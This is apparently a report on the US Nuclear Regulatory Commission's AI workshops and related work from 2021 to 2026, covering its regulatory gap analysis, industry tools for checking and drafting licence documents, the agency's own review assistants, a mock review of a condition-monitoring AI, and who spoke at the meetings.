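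Lee, White and their co-authors strengthen White's warning about testing. They state that nobody has a method for calculating the probability that an AI component will fail, and that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance. They therefore seek safety through the design of the whole system. If conventional equipment restricts an AI's output to a safe range, engineers can rely on that equipment. They also recommend using the simplest technology that will do the job, which sometimes means not using AI.

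Human supervision is a weaker safeguard than it may seem. Operators might second-guess an AI they do not understand, or they might trust one that usually works and stop checking it, which leaves the human "no longer an effective backup". This is a problem for level 2 of the NRC's scale, which depends on a person vetting the machine's recommendations.

The paper is neither a requirement nor guidance in any of the three countries, and approval by one regulator does not bind the others. A company wanting to sell the same AI system in all three would still face three reviews, though it could expect similar questions in each.

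### The gap analysis

The NRC looks at how people use AI in activities it already regulates, but it does not regulate AI itself. It therefore needed to know whether its existing rules would hinder those uses. It began studying this question in June 2023 and published its report in October 2024. The study covered the NRC's regulations and more than 500 of its non-binding regulatory guides. The *Project Plan for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* lists the study as the first task under the goal of being ready for regulatory decisions.

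Dennis presented the findings at the fifth workshop with Osvaldo Pensado of the Southwest Research Institute, the contract research organisation that carried out the analysis. According to Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*, around 430 people from 12 countries took part, the most at any workshop up to then.

The researchers started with the guides because these are often more detailed than the regulations. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, they asked three questions about each:

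1. Could someone use AI for the work the guide covers?
2. Is the guide flexible enough to allow it?
3. Does the guide give enough help in evaluating it?

A guide on a subject where AI has no plausible use would drop out at the first question. One that allowed AI but gave a reviewer no way to judge it would have a gap because of the third. The researchers found potential gaps in 71 guides, at most about one in seven. They then used those gaps to look for conflicts in the regulations themselves. They sorted the 71 guides into eight categories:

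- **Implied manual actions.** The wording implies that an operator or technician will do something that AI might do instead.
- **Special computations.** AI could perform some calculations where there are enough data to learn from, but the guides generally do not explain how to evaluate the results.
- **Preoperational and initial testing.** Guides list the systems to test before a plant starts operating, and the lists may leave out AI. AI in a safety system would need full testing, including of what happens when the software malfunctions.
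- **Habitability under autonomous operation.** Guides describe how to keep radiation low and the air breathable in the control room.
- **Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting.** The wording implies that people carry out these routine checks. This category contains the most guides.
- **Software for safety-related uses.** The guides are as adequate for AI as for other software but may need additions.
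- **Radiation safety support.** Companies may want language models to do some of the work of radiation safety staff.
- **Training and human factors.** If AI takes over some of the operators' tasks, it is unclear whether their training should still cover those tasks, or whether the AI needs a switch for handing control back.

The habitability guides, for example, were written for a plant with people in it. Clean air and low radiation let operators stay in the control room during an accident and keep running the plant. If an AI ran the plant with nobody there, clean air and low radiation would mainly protect the equipment, and the guides might need rewriting.

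Radiation safety is a harder case. A language model could track federal and state rules, recommend actions and write reports, but both the guides and the NRC's underlying requirements imply that only certified professionals can carry out certain tasks. Changing the guides alone would therefore not be enough.

Conflicts of that kind were uncommon. Most regulations require an action but do not specify that a human must perform it, and most do not prescribe a method of calculation. The main regulations that do restrict the method cover emergency cooling of the reactor core and fracture toughness, a material's resistance to cracking. These call for physics-based models, so a neural network trained only on data would probably not qualify.

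The NRC called the framework "generally sufficient", with some areas where clarification or more guidance might help. That seems a fair reading of the rules, but the NRC had only compared them with hypothetical uses of AI, and nobody had taken a real application through the process. Dennis qualified the finding in early 2025, after staff had presented the analysis to the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*, he called the regulations "fairly flexible" but said it got "a little more nuanced" when a company had to show that an AI system was explainable enough to meet them.

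The Southwest Research Institute thought writing a few general guides would be more practical than adding passages on AI to 71 existing ones. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) lists the institute's six recommendations. Four were for guidance on data quality, systematic testing that covers rare events, fail-safe design, and the testing and documentation of computations. The fifth was to study other federal agencies' work; Lamb mentions the regulators of medicines and aviation as possible models. The sixth was a pilot program to evaluate a technology the industry was likely to use.

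Some of this resembles advice the NRC had put off in 2022. The pilot program is similar to NEI's "dry run". The institute's idea of fail-safe design includes detecting unfamiliar inputs, as Edward Chen had proposed, and also recognising abnormal outputs and stopping errors from spreading. Like Tyler Cody, the institute wanted more than the usual test on data set aside for it. An internal working group took up the six recommendations and reported at the 2025 workshop.

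### Industry's requests in 2024

The fifth workshop opened with the NRC's plans for its own use of AI, which companies had urged in 2021. Nuclear Engineering International reported that staff had identified 61 possible uses and judged that existing AI tools suited 36 of them. At the workshop, staff presented BALTO, the reactor core design software they had first described in 2021, and a project with Purdue University that uses machine learning to recognise cyber threats. A representative of an NRC region proposed using AI and mobile devices in inspections.

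Lamb also summarised two panels of outside speakers. X-energy was using machine learning to forecast when equipment would need maintenance. Blue Wave AI Labs, whose tools were among the few in service in 2021, now offered several for managing reactor cores and one for improving the accuracy of documents. The Pressurized Water Reactor Owners Group, through which companies that run these reactors work together, discussed more ambitious uses, including limiting the effects of accidents and training operators.

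Much of the panel on nuclear materials, waste and permitting was about paperwork. Microsoft presented a generative AI system that writes application documents for small modular reactors from project information. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory showed PolicyAI, which includes a search tool for environmental reviews and software for sorting public comments. Three years earlier, at the third workshop, NuclearN had predicted that language models would soon draft technical documents. Microsoft was now promoting that use to reactor developers, and NRC staff would have to review the resulting documents.

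NEI's James Slider argued for a flexible regulatory framework that would encourage innovation while keeping AI safe and transparent. The gap analysis suggested that the industry already had much of that flexibility but lacked clarity, and the two can conflict. A detailed guide would specify what evidence a company should submit, but it might tie the company to methods that were out of date within a few years. The general guides on data and testing that the Southwest Research Institute proposed look like a reasonable compromise.

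In the closing discussion, industry participants asked the NRC to consider regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator and a company work through a proposed use of a new technology outside a formal application. The company learns what evidence it would need, and the regulator learns how the technology works before ruling on it. The participants wanted sandboxes for safety-related uses of AI, which companies were least likely to attempt without guidance.

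White had described a British precedent for them at the fourth workshop. ONR had considered two uses of AI in this way, one to detect flaws in components and the other to control a robot inside a glovebox, a sealed container for handling radioactive material. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* (2023) reported in November that ONR and the Environment Agency had completed their pilot. The two agencies noted that there was still little established good practice against which to judge AI.

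Lamb recorded the request but no reply from the NRC. The NRC had labelled the meeting "Information with Q&A", like the 2021 workshops, so staff did not have to give participants a formal answer. Two months later the agency joined RegLab, an international trial of the sandbox idea, with the British and Canadian regulators, EPRI, AI suppliers and nuclear licensees. Slides from the NRC's 2025 workshop describe RegLab's subject as sound decision-making when using AI and do not connect it with the request made in Rockville. RegLab gave the NRC some experience of sandboxes, but it was not the American programme for safety-related uses that the companies had requested.

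## The workshops and symposia of 2025 and 2026

After 2024 the NRC held two public meetings on AI each year instead of one. It added a half-day symposium, held on March 13, 2025, and March 12, 2026. The sixth and seventh workshops took place on September 24, 2025, and September 15, 2026. People could attend all four meetings at NRC headquarters or online.

The subject had also changed since 2021, when much of the software that companies presented sorted reports or looked for patterns in plant data. Many speakers now presented language models that search, check or write regulatory documents. The agendas on the NRC's web page list two talks on such tools in 2024, by Microsoft and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, and five at the sixth workshop, not counting NEI's talk, which partly covered them.

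One of the five, by NuclearN, concerned NRC rule 50.59, which lets a licensee make some changes to a plant without asking the agency first. Software that helps decide whether a change qualifies could save engineers a lot of work, but a wrong answer could mean that the NRC never reviews a change it should have reviewed.

The NRC (2026) said the seventh workshop would include demonstrations of its own AI tools, talks on industry's work and an open discussion. Caroline Carusone, by then the agency's chief AI officer, was to open the meeting and was the only speaker listed on the published agenda as of August. NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a web page from November, confirms that the workshop took place and covered internal tools and regulatory questions.

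The page has that title because an executive order of September 29, 2026, led the NRC to start writing "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence". The agency says both terms refer to the same technologies.

### Industry tools for finding and checking rules

Slider and Voelsing (2025) presented *Nuclear Industry Use of AI* for NEI at the sixth workshop. They described "rapid and accelerating" adoption of AI, with hundreds of use cases across all plant departments. A "use case" can be an idea or a trial, so far fewer tools may be in daily use.

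Many of these uses help staff find information or automate routine paperwork, and NEI said people still check the results and make the decisions. It saw a lot of value in uses that need no NRC approval. NEI said the first applications to the agency would probably involve image or other pattern recognition, with generative AI "a bit further out", but it gave no dates.

NEI was also about to offer its members a tool for checking whether a draft submission meets NRC requirements. Jensen Hughes built it, and Miller (2025), in *From Buzzword to Bottom Line*, described how it works:

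1. The user uploads regulatory documents or picks an existing collection.
2. A language model extracts the requirements.
3. The user edits the list and saves it for later use.
4. The user uploads the draft, and the model assesses it against each requirement and gives the supporting information.

The second step matters most because if the model misses a requirement and the user does not notice, the final check will not catch it either. Saving a corrected list helps because experts can review it once and colleagues can reuse it.

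Jensen Hughes based the design on its experience with an earlier chatbot. According to Miller, younger staff explored the chatbot and found it useful. Older staff worried about hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up), typed short queries as they would into a search engine, and did not want to ask follow-up questions. The firm therefore wanted a tool that needed little typing but still did a thorough analysis.

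NEI planned a six-month pilot to learn whether members valued the tool, what it would cost to run, and whether they preferred a fixed procedure to an open-ended chatbot. Slider and Voelsing's list of things to measure did not include the share of requirements missed, though a licensee would presumably want to know it. Voelsing and a speaker from the plant owner Southern Company reported on the pilot, by then called RegCheckr, at the March 2026 symposium.

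A larger project went from proposal to launch over the same meetings. INPO presented a plan for a central industry AI model in March 2025, and NEI described it in September as the Nuclear Industry Large Language Model. By March 2026 it had apparently become the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), which had the same sponsor and the same three intended uses. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026) lists these uses as explaining key topics to staff (led by NEI), searching reports of past events (led by INPO), and planning how to troubleshoot faulty equipment (led by EPRI).

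NIVA uses retrieval-augmented generation. When someone asks a question, the software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. This makes the answer less likely to contain made-up facts and lets the reader check the source. Each partner keeps its documents on its own systems, which matters because much of what INPO and EPRI hold is not public. Austin marked all his screenshots "unverified output" and gave no accuracy figures.

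Atomic Canyon, which developed NIVA, and the industry bodies opened it to the whole US fleet on August 18, 2026, as reported in Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes two assistants at launch, one for industry knowledge and one for operating experience. The launch did not include EPRI's troubleshooting assistant, which Austin had scheduled for the second quarter.

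### Drafting licence applications

Other speakers wanted AI to write the documents as well as search them, which could save a lot of work. The NRC's review of one application from NuScale, a developer of small reactors, took over 250,000 staff hours and covered about two million pages, according to *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026).

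Microsoft and Idaho National Laboratory were working together on a Microsoft tool that drafts permit and licensing documents. In *AI For Permitting*, Microsoft's Lacich told the sixth workshop that the tool could save 25% to 75% of the cost of compiling new permit documents. An engineer uploads design documents and calculations, and the tool retrieves relevant passages and drafts each section in response to a prompt. People then verify the documents, and Idaho National Laboratory stressed that the tool does no safety analysis of its own.

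Sinha Roy and colleagues, who work at the laboratory, planned a careful test. The tool would write a preliminary safety analysis for DOME, a site in Idaho for testing small experimental reactors. People had already written one, and the Department of Energy had approved it, so there was something to compare the draft with. The plan has three checks:

- The test team looks for errors, omissions and hallucinations, and generates sections more than once to see whether the content stays the same.
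- Safety analysts who had no part in the original score the draft for accuracy and completeness.
- Department of Energy staff carry out a mock review of a later version, written to a different template, using the criteria they apply to real documents.

The first round will still be easier than real work because the team will choose source documents for each section by looking at the approved analysis and consulting the people who wrote it. A company preparing its first application would have neither, and a missing source is one of the risks Sinha Roy and colleagues name.

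In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that, in a separate demonstration, software from Everstar, a start-up, had converted a safety analysis written under the department's own rules into sections equivalent to an NRC licence application. The software produced 208 pages in one day, a job that the department said normally takes a team four to six weeks. It also listed missing information. An expert checked the output and judged it rigorous.

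This is good evidence that drafting can be much faster, but weaker evidence about the whole process, because the department did not report how long the expert's check took or how many errors the expert found. The reactor was a generic design, so the NRC had no real application to rule on, and the department was still developing a way to grade the software's performance.

The department also cited a recent study as showing that AI could cut both drafting and review times by up to 50%. The wording closely matches the abstract of the test plan by Sinha Roy and colleagues. The plan contains no measurements, so the 50% is best read as a hoped-for reduction.

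### The NRC's own tools and the 2025 plan

The NRC was adopting similar tools to review what companies send it. In August 2025 it launched SimplifAI, a chatbot for staff that runs on an OpenAI model and draws its answers from NRC documents instead of the web, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026).

At the sixth workshop, Nakanishi showed in *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews* how NRC staff were trying AI on applications to raise a reactor's power. A review covers about 120 technical areas, involves 17 branches of the agency, and is meant to take less than 12 months. Staff use "companions", versions of SimplifAI each set up for one job with fixed instructions, selected documents and tested prompts.

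The project manager's companion summarises the application and checks whether it is complete. It also sorts the sections into three bins under the NRC's "graded approach" and gives a reason for each choice. Another companion, for technical reviewers, compares the application with earlier ones and checks it against questions the NRC asked previous applicants.

Summaries are low-risk, since a reviewer can compare them with the original. Sorting needs more care, because a graded approach gives some sections less scrutiny than others, and a wrongly sorted section might not be checked again. Nakanishi said the companions must support professional judgement and that a person must stay involved. That rule is sensible, but the 2024 paper by the American, British and Canadian regulators had warned that people may stop checking a system that usually works.

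If similar AI models write an application, check it for gaps and then help the NRC review it, they could all miss the same problem. Microsoft's drafting tool came with OpenAI models too, though users can choose others. Keeping some reviewers who work without AI would be one way to find problems the models all missed.

Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, said in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) that AI was already shortening reviews. It is hard to know how much of the improvement is due to AI, because the NRC was changing its reviews in other ways at the same time. Nakanishi's team, for example, was examining which of its usual questions to applicants were still necessary.

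Most of the agency's other uses of AI were at an early stage. FedScoop reported in March 2026 that the NRC's public inventory listed four, two of them in service, while some other agencies listed hundreds. Sall said that the NRC had grouped many small uses together and that most were pilots. She thought that moving too fast would have set the agency back.

Outsiders benefited from some of this work. Flanders and Sall (2025) reported in *NRC's AI Journey* that the NRC had released curated datasets to the public. They also promised an updated public search for ADAMS, the NRC's document library, with a way for software to retrieve full texts. In 2021, companies had asked for easier searching.

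On September 29, 2025, five days after the sixth workshop, the NRC published a second AI strategic plan. *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (Flanders) focused on the data, infrastructure, governance and staff skills the agency needs to use AI itself. The 2023 plan, which the NRC was still carrying out, was mainly about reviewing AI that companies use.

The NRC attributes the 2025 plan to an executive order on American leadership in AI and a White House budget office memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI. The workshops may have influenced some of its contents, but they were not the reason for it. The plan followed the sixth workshop by five days, which left little time to use anything said there.

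### A trial review of an AI application

A "tabletop" exercise was the nearest thing to a real test of the NRC's review process for AI in plants themselves. It concerned condition monitoring, the use of sensor data to tell whether equipment is developing a fault. Companies were interested in this use. RegLab, the international sandbox trial, was also on the programme of the sixth workshop. According to the American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*, RegLab's participants saw considerable value in AI for real-time monitoring but found it difficult to justify technically. They also concluded that being able to explain an AI system is not enough where the safety consequences are high.

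*What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes an exercise in which Argonne National Laboratory played the applicant and wrote a mock safety submission. Sandia National Laboratories devised a way to evaluate the submission and sent back questions, as NRC reviewers would.

The equipment was a sodium purification system at an Argonne test facility. Some advanced reactors use liquid sodium as a coolant, and impurities can block the pipes. A "cold trap" removes the impurities by cooling the sodium until they come out of solution.

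Argonne's software has a physical model of the system, which engineers calibrate with data from normal operation. When sensor readings differ from the model's predictions by more than the expected uncertainty, the software treats the differences as symptoms. It then ranks the possible faults by probability, in the manner of Bayes' theorem:

P(fault | symptoms) = P(symptoms | fault) × P(fault) / P(symptoms)

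P(fault) is the prior, the probability of the fault before anyone sees the symptoms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an odd temperature reading appears in 90% of cold trap faults and 30% of sensor faults. With equal priors, the trap would be the more likely fault. But if sensors fail four times as often (8% against 2%), multiplying each prior by the matching percentage gives 0.024 for the sensor and 0.018 for the trap. If there are no other candidates, the probability that the sensor is at fault is 57%. The choice of priors can change the diagnosis, and one of the questions to Argonne was how to set them.

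Sandia evaluated the submission in two steps. The first was a check on whether it was ready for review, using five areas with four levels each. The lowest and highest levels were:

| Area | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Unknown | High confidence after testing with end users, with strong estimates of uncertainty |
| Bias and robustness | Not considered | Continuous testing |
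| Transparency | A black box | Users understand accurately how it works |
| Safety and security | Unknown | High confidence that nobody has tampered with it |
| Usability | None | Intuitive, and adapts to the user and task |

The second step was to assess how the AI affects the safety of the whole system, using the same five areas. Vilim and colleagues pointed out that the best-performing model may not make the safest system. For example, an accurate model that operators misread could be less safe than a less accurate one they understand.

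Some of the resulting questions were about method, such as how Argonne had divided its data between training and testing. Others were about the model's behaviour, such as what happens when someone removes a faulty sensor. Most were about using the model in a plant, including what performance is good enough, when the model needs recalibrating, and how its output fits with maintenance procedures. Vilim and colleagues concluded that developers should consider these questions while designing the AI, and that applicants would write more thorough submissions if they knew the criteria in advance.

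The exercise gave companies a useful preview of the questions, but it did not establish how accurate the AI had to be. Vilim and colleagues left that to future work and said the answer should depend on how errors affect safety. The case was also fairly easy, because a model based on known physics is simpler to explain than a neural network trained only on data.

Vilim and colleagues did not mention NEI's "dry run" proposal or the Southwest Research Institute's pilot program as the origin of the exercise. They also did not report how much effort the review took, which NEI had wanted to know.

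They expected to publish the full report in early 2026, but it was still a draft when they discussed it at the symposium on March 12. That May, *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers* (Iyengar, 2026) listed five recent NRC research reports on condition monitoring, but not the tabletop report. This is only weak evidence that the report was still unpublished, since Iyengar works in a different division from Dennis.

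One of the five, from February 2026, discusses matching scrutiny to risk. It considers how important the component is to safety, what happens if the software fails, how well proven the technology is, and whether the software describes, diagnoses or predicts. These factors resemble some of the characteristics the NRC proposed in 2023.

### The working group on gaps

The internal working group that took up the gap analysis had to decide what kind of guidance to write. Dennis presented its conclusions at the sixth workshop. The group considered nine options and preferred five:

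- a technical report in the NRC's NUREG series
- a research information letter, which passes research findings to the offices that use them
- interim staff guidance
- a desk guide for staff
- a single regulatory guide covering all uses of AI

It was less supportive of writing new regulations, revising guides one by one, relying on standards from professional societies, or changing nothing. Existing professional standards did not readily cover the gaps.

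The group recommended that each technical field choose its own format for guidance, starting with the uses of AI most likely to affect regulated work, such as monitoring and cybersecurity. A desk guide might suit inspectors but would not help someone writing a cybersecurity plan. The Southwest Research Institute instead advised writing a few general guides. The group's approach should produce something useful sooner, since staff could write a desk guide largely by themselves, but a company with an unusual application could wait longer for guidance.

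By then the group had made a recommendation about guidance but had not written the guidance. Dennis acknowledged that without guidance neither applicants nor reviewers could easily tell whether an application was complete, and suggested that companies talk to the NRC before applying. He also asked industry whether it wanted the NRC to write the guidance or preferred to lead the work itself.

### Who spoke

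The published agendas for the first six workshops and both symposia list 146 speakers and session chairs, counting each person once per meeting. They omit the presenters of a short research session in March 2026.

| Speakers | 2021 to 2024 | 2025 and 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | 32 | 17 | 49 |
| NRC contractors | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| National laboratories | 10 | 11 | 21 |
| Industry bodies | 9 | 7 | 16 |
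| Reactor vendors and developers | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Plant owners | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Software firms | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Consultancies | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Other US agencies | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Universities | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Foreign and international bodies | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Non-profits | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Industry bodies, vendors, plant owners and software firms together supplied a quarter of the speakers up to 2024 and about two fifths afterwards. No foreign regulators were on the agendas after 2023. The three later appearances in that row were all by staff of the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body.

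None of the agendas lists a trade union, a state government or a group that campaigns on nuclear safety. Plant workers would have to supervise much of this AI, and campaigners might have questioned the claimed savings more closely than the firms selling the tools did.

Such groups could still attend and comment, and the NRC (2025) said it wanted feedback from the sixth workshop to inform its future approach. They could also apply to speak at the March 2026 symposium, but the NRC (2026) announced the call for proposals on February 2 with a deadline of February 6.
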